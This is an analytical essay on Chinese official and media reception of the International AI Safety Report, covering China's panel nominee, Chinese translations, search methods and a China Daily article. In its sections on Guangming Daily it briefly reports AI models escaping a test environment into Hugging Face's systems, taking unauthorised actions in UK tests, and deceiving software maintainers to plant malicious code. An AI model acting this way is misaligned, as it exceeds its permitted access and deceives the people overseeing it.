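# Chinese Official and Media Reception of the International AI Safety Report

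## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what is China's part in it?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific literature on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots and coding agents. The British government commissioned it after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has chaired it from the start. Two full editions have appeared, in January 2025 and February 2026, along with an interim edition and two shorter updates. China attended the Bletchley summit, signed its declaration, and has had a scientist on the report's advisory panel ever since. The rules give governments no way to back the text, so that seat alone is little evidence of what Beijing thinks of the report, though journalists have often described it as Chinese backing.

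### Origin and editions

At Bletchley, 30 nations agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, through an independent international report, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* web page. Britain, as host, asked Bengio to deliver it, at first under the name "State of the Science" report. On 1 February 2024, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the advisory panel and a longer title. The UK government's press release, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, named China among the countries supplying expertise. Bengio wrote in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the inspiration was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science.

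Britain still runs the report through a secretariat at the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025), with help from Mila, the Montreal research institute where Bengio is scientific adviser. The 2026 edition lists nine secretariat staff at the British institute and five at Mila, and the British Crown owns the copyright. In 2025 the UK government undertook to keep the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home, but there is no sign of one in the 2026 edition. Anyone in Beijing who wanted to call the report a Western product could cite its staffing and copyright.

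The dates of the two updates come from *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), a PR Newswire release by the Chair's office. The office introduced the updates because the field was moving too fast for one report a year.

| Date | Publication | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report, 75 experts | Seoul summit, May 2024 |
| 29 January 2025 | First full edition, 96 experts | Paris summit, February 2025 |
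| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update, on capabilities and what they imply for risk | None |
| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update, on technical safeguards and risk management | None |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition, over 100 experts | New Delhi summit, February 2026 |

No further edition or update appears to have followed by early December 2026. The International AI Safety Report is easy to confuse with the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, since both review the science of AI risk for governments. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered the UN report in July.

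Each full edition describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can manage those risks, without recommending policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limit the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of the UN panel. They leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which Bengio (2025) covered in *International AI Safety Report*. The 2025 edition also had a section on the global divide in AI research and development, but the 2026 edition has no section of that name.

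### How an edition gets written

The procedure goes back to a short set of rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which Britain published on the day it unveiled the panel. With the fuller account of the review process in the 2026 edition, it runs like this:

1. Each government invited to Bletchley nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. The EU, the UN and (since the first full edition) the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, do the same.
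2. The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. Governments have no vote on either.
3. The writers draft. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. Under the 2024 rules the panel meets at least twice for each report.
4. The writers consider the comments and take up those they think appropriate. If panel members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and the Chair also has the last word on scope and wording.
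5. Panel members see a near-final version. Anyone who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The report's procedure includes no vote, signature or round of government approval. The IPCC served as its model, but governments must approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. Both full editions of the AI report carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, though one edition says only that it does not necessarily represent them. The 2026 edition adds that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

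The only visible result of the provision for dissent is a page of "differing views" in the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Every entry came from the Irish member, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the tone too negative and wanted more on human rights. The Chinese member's absence from that page shows at most that China's nominee did not want a public objection on the record in May 2024, and nearly all the other members made the same choice. A member who disagreed could have stayed quiet or won the point in an earlier draft, and the published editions do not show which comments came from whom.

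### China's nominee

That member is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research body. He is listed for China in the interim edition and the first full one. Two documents suggest he had the same role in the second. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice puts him in China's seat on the July 2025 panel list. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) includes China among the nominating countries and names him as one of 92 authors.

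The July 2025 list marks Australia and the Philippines, which both had members on the earlier panel, as "awaiting nomination", and the rules call for a review of membership after every summit. So Beijing was probably asked again for a nominee after the Paris summit, and either named the same man or left him in place. The lists do not show which Chinese ministry nominated him.

Zeng is a scientist with official appointments rather than a government official. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a profile for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a board member of China's national committee on AI governance. According to GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, that committee is under the Ministry of Science and Technology. For the 2025 edition, France sent its national AI coordinator and the United States sent a Commerce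 Department official, while Germany and India, like China, sent researchers. A serving official's comments are easier to read as a government's position than a professor's.

If he is comfortable with the text, that may also reflect his own views. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, a Californian research institute that campaigns on AI risk, quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. Given that view, he has little reason to object when an international report discusses loss of control over AI.

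Other people from Chinese institutions take part without being nominated by any government. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University are senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI is in the writing group. The Chinese AI company Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no mainland Chinese company is on the reviewers' list for 2026.

### "Backed by 30 countries"

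On the day the first full edition came out, the Associated Press' *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* described it as "backed by 30 countries including the U.S. and China" and presented this as a rare case of cooperation between the two. A year later, TIME's newsletter *AI could reshape clinical trials and the business of pharma* went further, describing the second edition as "cosigned" by 30 governments and international organisations, including China.

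Official statements have also overstated the countries' role in the report. When the interim edition appeared, the UK government described the research as "supported by over 30 nations". In a February 2024 press release, Bengio promised that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules published the same day do not give them that role. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) said that governments and international bodies had nominated all 96 experts, when they had nominated only the 33 on the panel and Bengio had picked the writers and advisers. In November 2025 the Chair's office still called the report "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". By February 2026, in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the office said more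 narrowly that the report is backed by an advisory panel nominated by the countries, which fits the rules. Only 29 countries nominated someone for the second edition, so the total passes 30 only if the UN, the EU and the OECD are counted.

The United States is the missing country. A Commerce Department lawyer represented it on the July 2025 list, but the 2026 edition does not list it, and TIME reported that the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the report. This is the best argument that a place on the list means something, since a government that wanted its name off could evidently have it removed. Beijing left its name on, but I think this shows only that it was willing to be seen taking part.

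Nominating an expert to the panel is a weaker act than using the report the expert reviewed. A ministry or a newspaper can mention the report (name it), cite it (rely on it for a claim) or endorse it (approve of it as an authority). Filling a panel seat does none of these. British, South Korean, French and Indian ministers have publicly gone further by signing forewords. No Chinese minister has, but the forewords go to Britain and to the host of the next summit, and China has not hosted one, so the lack of a Chinese foreword doesn't show how China regards the report. Australia is a fairer comparison. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page presents the second edition to the Australian public and names the country's panel member and its other contributors, without approving any of the findings. China could do the same without diplomatic harm. The British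 notice of July 2025 says panel members "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", and Britain has published a Chinese translation of the first edition's executive summary.

### The Chinese institutions

Who in China mentions the report matters as much as whether anyone does. Four government bodies share most of the work on AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China at the UN and in other international talks. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and takes the lead on rules for generative AI. It is also an office of the Communist Party.

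The Cyberspace Administration also guides TC260, a committee that writes technical standards for cybersecurity. TC260 issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance on AI risks that has gone through three versions since 2024. The framework is the Chinese official document closest in subject to Bengio's report. The "safety" in the framework's title translates *anquan*, which also means "security", so a Chinese text about *anquan* may cover hacking and political stability as well as accidents and loss of control.

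State media differ in rank and readership. Xinhua is the state news agency, and papers across the country reprint its articles. People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, is the most authoritative. It also owns Global Times, a more combative tabloid. China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN work mainly in foreign languages. An article in China Daily is therefore good evidence of what China wants foreigners to read, but much weaker evidence of what officials in Beijing read.

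Think tanks are harder to place because their closeness to government varies. The closest are institutes that belong to a ministry or agency, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works for the industry ministry, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. State-backed research bodies come next: the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. University centres have more freedom. One at Fudan University in Shanghai published a commentary on the second edition within weeks, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, by two research assistants (Liu and Yuan, 2026). Concordia AI, a private consultancy, is the furthest from government. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents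 itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is a network of existing institutions that spans these groups.

Individuals also work across them, most of all Zeng, who holds China's seat on the panel. He leads an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event launched by the Cyberspace Administration. His co-leader, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, informally reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Contributors to the programme's earlier study, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, included staff of CAICT and of the agency that manages China's internet domain names. Contributors to its successor, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), include Malcolm Murray,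 who led a chapter of the International AI Safety Report's second edition. The programme has thus involved both people close to Chinese regulators and people who wrote the International AI Safety Report.

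## In what form did the report reach Chinese readers, and how can its use be traced?

The British government translated the executive summaries of the interim edition of May 2024 and the first full edition into Chinese. No complete edition seems to exist in Chinese, and searches in December 2026 found no translation by a Chinese ministry, university or think tank. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the same searches also missed Chinese documents that certainly exist.

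### The summary of the 2025 edition

The cover of the Chinese text gives its title as *国际人工智能安全报告* ("International AI Safety Report") (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). It also gives a second title, 先进人工智能安全国际科学报告, which translates the report's older name, "International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI". The document is under British Crown copyright and has a serial number from Britain's technology ministry. It credits no translator or Chinese publisher.

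The UK government added the Chinese translation to its web page for the report on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the English edition came out and a week after the Paris summit closed. It posted Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish summaries at the same time. These five languages and English are the six official languages of the UN, so the Chinese version looks like part of a standard diplomatic set rather than an approach to China in particular. The government has since withdrawn the page because the report moved to its own website.

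The summary contains, in order, the list of contributors, a statement of aims, a note by Bengio on developments after the writing stopped on 5 December 2024, the key findings, and a summary of the three main parts (capabilities, risks and risk management). It leaves out the chapters and the references, so anyone who wants to check a finding needs the English version. For example, a Chinese reader can learn that AI systems sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at planning the production of biological weapons, but not which experiments showed this.

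Two passages concern China directly. In his note, Bengio credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with progress in cutting the cost of "inference scaling" (giving a model more computing power for a single problem). According to the summary, the development of general-purpose AI is concentrated in a few Western countries and China.

The translation is readable but careless. One sentence about new research on bias and loss of control appears twice in a row in slightly different words, and a sentence in the closing paragraph has no verb. The English describes the research as not yet "settled science", but the Chinese is closer to "not yet scientific content". The Chinese disclaimer refers to the views of "government personnel" (政府人员), while the English refers to the views of governments. This is probably a slip, but a Chinese official would check the disclaimer to see whether the text commits Beijing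 to anything.

### "General-purpose AI", "safety" and "loss of control"

"General-purpose AI", which covers today's chatbots, is the hardest of the three terms to translate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system with the full range of human mental abilities, which may not exist yet. The usual Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能, literally "general AI". The Chinese translation of the interim edition's summary, *先进人工智能安全国际科学报告*, used the same term for general-purpose AI almost throughout.

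They did define the term at the start as AI that can carry out various tasks. But a reader who skipped the definition would read that the leading "AGI" language models of five years earlier rarely produced a coherent paragraph, and that today's "AGI" is widely thought to be unable to escape human control.

The translators changed 通用人工智能 to 通用型人工智能 in the 2025 summary, adding the character 型 ("type"), presumably to distinguish general-purpose AI from AGI. The old term still appears in a chart caption and in a sentence about the benefits of AI. Yao Xu (姚旭), Jiang Tianjiao (江天骄) and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) use a third term in *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"). They keep 通用人工智能 for AGI and write 通用目的人工智能 ("general-aim AI") when they translate the title of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

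The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security". *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, says the word has political weight in China because balancing security with development is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, used "Safety/Security" in the title when it covered a 2025 report on AI *anquan* by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank.

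The report's translators mostly kept the ambiguity of 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". They added a second word, 安保, which suggests guards and physical protection, only once, where Bengio's note has "safety and security" side by side. Chinese readers also can't see the British institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security", because 英国人工智能安全研究所 translates both names. That Chinese name appears in the 2025 summary and in a Chinese newspaper in August 2026.

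失控 is an accurate translation of "loss of control" and a very ordinary word. In the summary, it refers to a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The newspaper article just mentioned, *当AI开始“越界”，国际社会如何扎紧安全藩篱* ("When AI starts to 'cross the line', how can the world secure the safety fence?") by Cao Yuanlong (曹元龙, 2026), uses the word more loosely. It ran in Guangming Daily, a party newspaper aimed at intellectuals, and applies 失控 to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident was much narrower than the report's scenario. So a Chinese text can warn of 失控 without having been influenced by Bengio's report.

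A rarer phrase is better evidence that a text drew on the report. One example is 证据困境 ("evidence dilemma"), which the summary uses for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. The idea without the phrase proves little. Xinhua's *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026) ("UN report calls for AI governance to be improved soon") makes the same point without the phrase, and its source was the UN scientific panel.

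### Chinese versions of the other editions

| Edition | Chinese text |
|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Executive summary, from the UK government |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Executive summary, key findings and Chair's note, from the UK government |
| Key Updates, October and November 2025 | None found |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | None found |

The interim summary is less polished than its successor. Each page still has the British civil service marking "OFFICIAL", Bengio's name does not appear, and a sentence about watermarks stops halfway through.

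After that, the copies found are in English. Fxbaogao (发现报告), a Chinese document-sharing site, offers the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues under the title 2026年国际人工智能安全报告, but the file is the English text. The site lists the issuer as "British government" (英国政府), probably because of the copyright line, so someone who first found the report there would take it for a British government publication. The site also has the first Key Update, titled *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025), with "first key update" after the colon. It lists the issuer as an "unknown institution", and the text is again in English.

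Tsinghua University's school of public policy translated into Chinese the full text of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024). The paper came out on 20 May 2024, the same month as the report's interim edition, and covers some of the same dangers, including an irreversible loss of human control. Three of its authors, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue Lan, have posts at Tsinghua. Yao and Zhang also advise on the report, but they did not write it, and a journal article is far less work to translate than a full edition. Tsinghua's different treatment of the paper and the report is therefore better evidence of whose work it promotes than of any objection to the report.

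### Telling a mention from a citation or an endorsement

The Fxbaogao listing is a bare mention: it shows that the file was available in China, and leaves open whether anyone there read it.

The practical test for a citation is whether a claim would lose its source if the report's name were removed. Citing a figure in this way does not commit the writer to the rest of the report. Yao Xu and colleagues meet the test because they take two findings from the 2026 edition: that AI agents can complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human programmer about 30 minutes, and that the length of task they can handle doubles every seven months. The state newspaper China Daily did the same in February 2026 with figures on Chinese models.

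The same Fudan study also praises a different edition, calling the publication of the January 2025 report a landmark (标志性进展) in scientists' efforts to cooperate on AI safety. This shows that researchers at a university centre approve of the exercise, but it doesn't show that they accept every finding or that Beijing shares their view.

Not every source passes through these levels in order. A minister could praise the report in a speech without having used any of it, and a critic could cite it in order to attack it. A record of each use therefore needs to include who made it and in which language, as well as its level.

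### Searching for the report in Chinese

No single search term will find every Chinese reference to the report, because its title appears in several forms. Besides the two British titles, the Fudan study uses 2026年国际AI安全报告, with "AI" in Latin letters. The Chinese website of the Carnegie Council, an American ethics organisation, uses 高级人工智能安全国际科学报告, with a different word for "advanced". That page reads like machine translation. It calls Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI 关义伍, although the British summary gives her Chinese name as 吴君仪, and it also gets the company's name wrong. A search for either correct Chinese name would miss the page.

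Searching for Bengio's name is similarly unreliable. The Fudan and Tsinghua texts spell it 本吉奥, and 本希奥 is another possible spelling. The 2025 summary leaves the name in Latin letters and the interim summary omits it, so a search for either Chinese spelling will miss both official translations.

Four searches on 6 December 2026 show how much this matters:

| Type | Search terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
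| News | 国际人工智能安全报告 | 10 hits; the report's name appeared in none of the text they showed |
| Web | 先进人工智能安全国际科学报告 中文版 ("Chinese version") | 20 hits, 2 in Chinese: the interim summary and Tsinghua's translation of the *Science* paper |
| Web | 国际人工智能安全报告 执行摘要 中文 本吉奥 ("executive summary", "Chinese", "Bengio") | 20 hits, all in English |
| Web | The same, with 本希奥 | 19 hits, none in Chinese |

The third search is the most useful because some of the documents it should have returned are known. It did not return Britain's Chinese summary of the 2025 edition, which contains both the title and the words "executive summary", or the Fudan study, which contains the title and that spelling of Bengio's name. The only page it returned from a Chinese institution was the English commentary by Liu and Yuan, also from Fudan. The method may well miss other documents too.

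Two longer queries for a Chinese translation found none. The first, for the full text of the 2026 edition in Chinese (2026年国际人工智能安全报告 中文翻译 全文), turned up the Fudan study. The second was for a Chinese version from Concordia AI (安远AI 国际人工智能安全报告 中文版 翻译 发布), the most likely translator because Ng is one of the report's writers and the 2025 edition acknowledges the company's support. The searches could have missed a translation on WeChat, the messaging app where Chinese institutions publish much of their commentary, because search engines outside the app index its posts poorly.

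Web pages also disappear or never work properly. When DigiChina looked into CnAISDA in February 2025, its analysts found many dead links on the network's English-only website and only a few references to the network on Chinese social media. They also found one Chinese name translated into English differently on two sites. CnAISDA was created to represent China abroad, so a foreign report could easily leave even fewer traces.

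Search results differ by language even within one news agency. Xinhua's English story on the UN panel's preliminary report quotes Bengio on the growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour, but its Chinese story, published later the same day, does not name him. Someone who searched only in English would overestimate how visible Bengio is to Chinese readers.

### When silence is informative

The absence of the report from a Chinese text is usually not evidence of how it was received. A regulation that cites no sources would not mention it in any case, and a news story about one UN document would have little reason to mention another document. An omission can be informative only if the text names comparable foreign reports, which shows that its author was willing to use foreign work and had a place for it. The text must also be later than the edition in question, deal with the same subject, and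 be available in full.

Cao's article in Guangming Daily does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although it cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which houses the report's secretariat. Cao draws on the institute's own report of 4 August 2026, which covers 122 tests on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, with 19 violations in all. Cao also quotes a researcher at Imperial College London and a co-founder of Anthropic. Since he cites a British government body, distaste for such sources cannot explain the omission. A better explanation is that he was writing about incidents from that summer, and the second edition of the International AI Safety Report had come out in February. The omission suggests only that he did not turn to the report when writing about loss of control.

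Other omissions of the report are hard to interpret because the documents cited are not comparable to it. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes how, in early 2025, CAICT asked 17 Chinese companies to report how they were carrying out their voluntary safety commitments and pointed them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. CAICT could have left out Bengio's report simply because it is a review of evidence, while the frameworks are models for a company to copy.

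The same newsletter describes a closer match, a commentary on China's AI Safety Governance Framework by experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national research lab. The commentary quotes warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and from an international meeting of scientists in Venice. It came out after the interim edition of the report, so it would be informative if it didn't mention that edition. Confirming this requires reading the commentary itself, because the newsletter's summary could easily have omitted a citation.

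## How have Chinese state media covered the report?

The only state media article found on any edition of the report is *Experts examine AI's potential risks* by Yifan Xu (2026), which China Daily published in English on 14 February 2026. Xu treats the report as a credible international source and even repeats a warning that applies to China's most successful AI models. The searches found no article in Chinese, but they were too weak to rule one out.

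### What the searches found

In December 2026, fourteen web searches for the report that included the name of another state outlet found nothing.

| Outlet | Coverage of the report found |
|---|---|
| China Daily | One article, 14 February 2026, in English, own reporting from Washington. Main findings chosen: harm across borders, open-weight models, China's share of notable models, Chinese safety measures. China's participation: yes. British commission: no. |
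| Xinhua | None (8 searches) |
| Global Times | None (2 searches) |
| People's Daily | None (1 search) |
| Guangming Daily | None (1 search) |
| Science and Technology Daily | None (1 search) |
| CGTN | None (1 search) |

Searches found no state media coverage of the interim edition of May 2024 or the first full edition of January 2025. No search covered the two Key Updates of late 2025, so it is unknown whether state media reported on them.

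The "none" entries are poor evidence that the six outlets didn't cover the report. The fourteen searches returned no pages from these outlets on any subject, but other queries found articles on AI from four of them (Xinhua, Global Times, People's Daily and Guangming Daily), so the problem is probably with the searches.

The evidence against a big Xinhua story in Chinese is slightly stronger, because other papers would have reprinted it and the news search for the report's Chinese title found no copies. The search could much more easily have missed a short item in a single newspaper.

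Timing may explain some of the silence about the first full edition, which came out on 29 January 2025, Chinese New Year's Day. The holiday accounts for the lack of a story that day, but less well for the continued silence before the Paris summit opened on 10 February. The news should also have appealed to editors in Beijing. The Associated Press story, which the American insurance magazine Carrier Management (2025) also ran, mentions DeepSeek in the same sentence as the rare cooperation between Washington and Beijing. DeepSeek had just drawn worldwide attention with a cheap chatbot developed despite American controls on chip exports, so a Chinese newspaper could have translated that sentence to present China as responsible and technically strong.

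The British government's Chinese summary of the report came out later in February, so language was not much of an obstacle after that. The summary lists China's nominee, Zeng Yi (曾毅), near the top.

### The China Daily article

Xu wrote in response to a seminar on the report's second edition. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, held it on 10 February 2026, a week after the edition came out. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, spoke there, and Stephen Casper led the part on technical safeguards.

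The article clearly cites the report, but it is doubtful whether Xu also endorses it. Xu calls the report a "comprehensive global assessment", which sounds like praise but is close to the Chair's office's own label, an "internationally shared, science-based assessment", in PR Newswire's copy of the office's release. Still, Xu chose the word "global" and raises no doubts about the report's findings or authorship.

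According to Xu, the report drew on over 100 experts "nominated or supported" by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China. Bengio and colleagues explain that the countries and organisations nominated only the advisory panel, not all the experts. China did nominate a panel member, so Xu is right to include it, but the wording makes the governments' role in the report look larger than it was. Western organisations had made the same mistake, so there is no need to suspect a motive.

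Xu traces the report to the Bletchley Declaration, "signed by 28 countries, including China and the US", and does not mention that Britain commissioned the report, although this is in the office's press release. Readers would conclude that the report grew out of an agreement between governments, including China's. This is true, and about as favourable an account of the report's origins as a Chinese newspaper could give.

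Xu also didn't criticize Washington for its absence from the second edition. The edition's list of countries still includes China but not the United States, which a state newspaper reporting from the American capital might have been expected to point out. Xu mentions the United States only as a 2023 signatory, so the article doesn't read like an attempt to use the report against the Americans.

Xu writes that both the report and the participants stressed an urgent need for stronger international coordination, but none of the remarks in the article supports this. Clare talks about building a shared evidence base and understanding a "potentially quite wild situation", and Casper talks about safeguards. The only support is a sentence quoted from the report about harms crossing borders when developers in one country deploy their systems worldwide. That is a reason countries might want to coordinate,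 not a call to do so, and Xu notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. The emphasis was probably the newspaper's own. It is common in Chinese coverage. Six months later, an article by Cao Yuanlong in Guangming Daily had a section headed "Cooperation is the only way out" (合作是应对越界的唯一出路).

Xu takes two sets of facts about China from the second edition, one of them about technical strength. China produced 24.2 percent of the world's notable AI models in 2024, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have helped cut the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. Xu doesn't give the American share for comparison.

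The other set is about safety policy. Xu mentions version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework and the voluntary commitments that an industry alliance coordinated among 17 Chinese companies. This passage has the article's only subheading, "Framework highlighted". Xu writes that the framework "was highlighted" for its structured guidance, but doesn't make clear whether the report or the seminar's speakers highlighted it. In the report, the framework appears alongside the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a G7 reporting scheme. Xu leaves out both, so the report appears to single out China, although it presents the framework as one of several comparable efforts.

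*Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary by the Canadian sustainable development think tank IISD, highlights the report's finding that a small number of regulatory regimes are starting to make risk management practices legal requirements. Xu does not mention this trend, and both of the Chinese measures Xu describes are non-binding.

Xu's article is about AI's potential risks but describes very few of them. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs or loss of control. Clare told the seminar that the writers now had much more empirical evidence and more concrete cases than in 2023, but Xu describes none of these cases. IISD, by contrast, covers effects on the labour market, threats to human autonomy, and the report's case for making society more resilient, for instance by strengthening critical infrastructure. The Carrier Management text from the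 year before opens with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok".

The format may explain some of this, since a short seminar report follows what the speakers chose to discuss. But Xu went beyond the seminar for the figures on China, and could also have included a finding about cyberattacks.

Xu quotes only Clare, Casper and Bengio, none of whom is from a Chinese institution. Zeng or one of the report's senior advisers at Tsinghua University was the obvious person to ask. The newspaper claims a share in the report for China but doesn't show any Chinese scientist working on it, perhaps because its reporter was in Washington.

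### The warning about open-weight models

The article also discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Xu quotes the report's warning that developers cannot recall these models after release. Users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the models where nobody is monitoring them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. IISD also reports the last point, so Xu has not exaggerated it.

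Casper said at the seminar that developers of closed models have "a pretty rich toolkit" for making them safe, while the main bottlenecks for open models include risk management and governance as well as unsolved technical problems.

In the paragraph after the warning, Xu turns to the progress of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen series, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Moonshot's Kimi models. Xu presents them as a success and does not connect them with the danger.

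Even more oddly, Xu left out the part of the passage that suits China best. In the report's executive summary, the warning comes after an acknowledgement that open-weight models bring large benefits to research and business, especially for people with few resources. An editor looking for material favourable to Beijing would have kept that, so the omission is a good reason not to read every choice in the article as policy.

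Later state media coverage was much more favorable to open weights. China Daily's 31 July opinion piece, *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (2026), praised them for making AI accessible to everyone instead of leaving it to corporate tech giants. Two weeks later in Global Times, Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) celebrated Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download.

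Cao goes further and presents an open-weight model as a means of defence. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own hardware to help stop the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. Cao concludes that no company or country can make itself secure alone. The example is a fair reply to part of the warning, because the ability to run these models on one's own hardware makes them hard to monitor but also let Hugging Face use one without depending on an outside company. It does not address the problem that open-weight models cannot be recalled once released.

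One of the China Daily articles is an opinion column and the other is a news story, so the contrast between February and July does not show that the newspaper changed its position. The February article shows that a state newspaper could print an unwelcome finding and attribute it to the report without attacking the report. However, the article was in English and much less prominent than a front-page story in People's Daily.

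### Coverage in Chinese and in English

Chinese editors also publish warnings about AI risk for readers at home. In some respects, Cao's article in Guangming Daily is more alarming than Xu's. Cao describes a test at Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to deceive the maintainers of a software project so that it could plant malicious code. He also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who sees a 60 percent chance that AI systems will be able to create their own "offspring" without human help by the end of 2028. Shao Pengming (邵鹏鸣) of Shenzhen Technology University tells him that AI's ability to act autonomously is crossing a new technical threshold and that existing safety systems have fallen behind.

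Cao gives Chinese readers a detailed account of models slipping out of control, while Xu's article about the report tells foreign readers almost nothing on the subject. One would expect the opposite if Beijing kept safety talk mainly for audiences abroad. However, the models in Cao's story came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a Chinese newspaper risks little by being frank about American failures.

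Cao's account of international cooperation is more revealing than his choice of evidence. He ends with the events of 2026 that, in his view, are building a consensus on AI:

- the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance;
- the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with its high-level meeting on governance;
- the signing ceremony for the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed.

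The list does not include the New Delhi summit, which took place in the same year. Cao apparently thought of global AI governance in terms of the UN and China's own initiatives, and either did not think of the series of summits that began at Bletchley or did not consider it worth including.

Cao may not have chosen that frame himself. He ends by hoping that AI will become a powerful force for human well-being and the progress of civilisation, and Chen and Gu attribute almost the same words to Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference. Their article came out the evening before China Youth Online reposted Cao's. It also opens with questions very close to a list near the end of his, about thinking machines, decisions by algorithms, ethics, governance that can't keep pace, and a widening divide. Both articles probably drew on the speech or on official commentary about it.

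This suggests that the thin coverage may reflect editorial routine. State outlets write about AI governance when a Chinese leader gives a speech, when China hosts a conference, or when the UN acts, and the release of the International AI Safety Report involved none of these. Chinese editors could have ignored it without being told to and without disliking its contents.

The same pattern continued in the autumn. On 13 October 2026, the overseas edition of People's Daily ran a long Chinese article on "guardrails" for AI, which opened with the debates at the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. A search for the report's Chinese title returned the article, but search engines often return pages that are only on the same subject, so this doesn't show that the article mentions the report. The overseas edition is for Chinese readers abroad, so coverage in Chinese is not always meant for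 people in China. Xinhua named Bengio only in its English story on the UN panel, while its Chinese story quoted the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres.

The few articles available fit a pattern in which foreign readers hear about Bengio and his report, while domestic readers hear about AI risk from the UN, Chinese academics and American companies. But only one of these articles is about the report. A single Chinese-language story on the January 2025 edition in Xinhua or People's Daily would break the pattern, and such a story could plausibly exist.

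### Commercial media

No news article about the report from a commercial Chinese outlet turned up either. The closest source is the document-sharing site Fxbaogao, which has the second edition as well as the interim one, the latter under the title *2024先进人工智能安全性评估国际科学报告中期报告* (Bengio, 2024). This title adds the word "evaluation" (评估), which makes the document sound more like a set of safety tests than a review of research.

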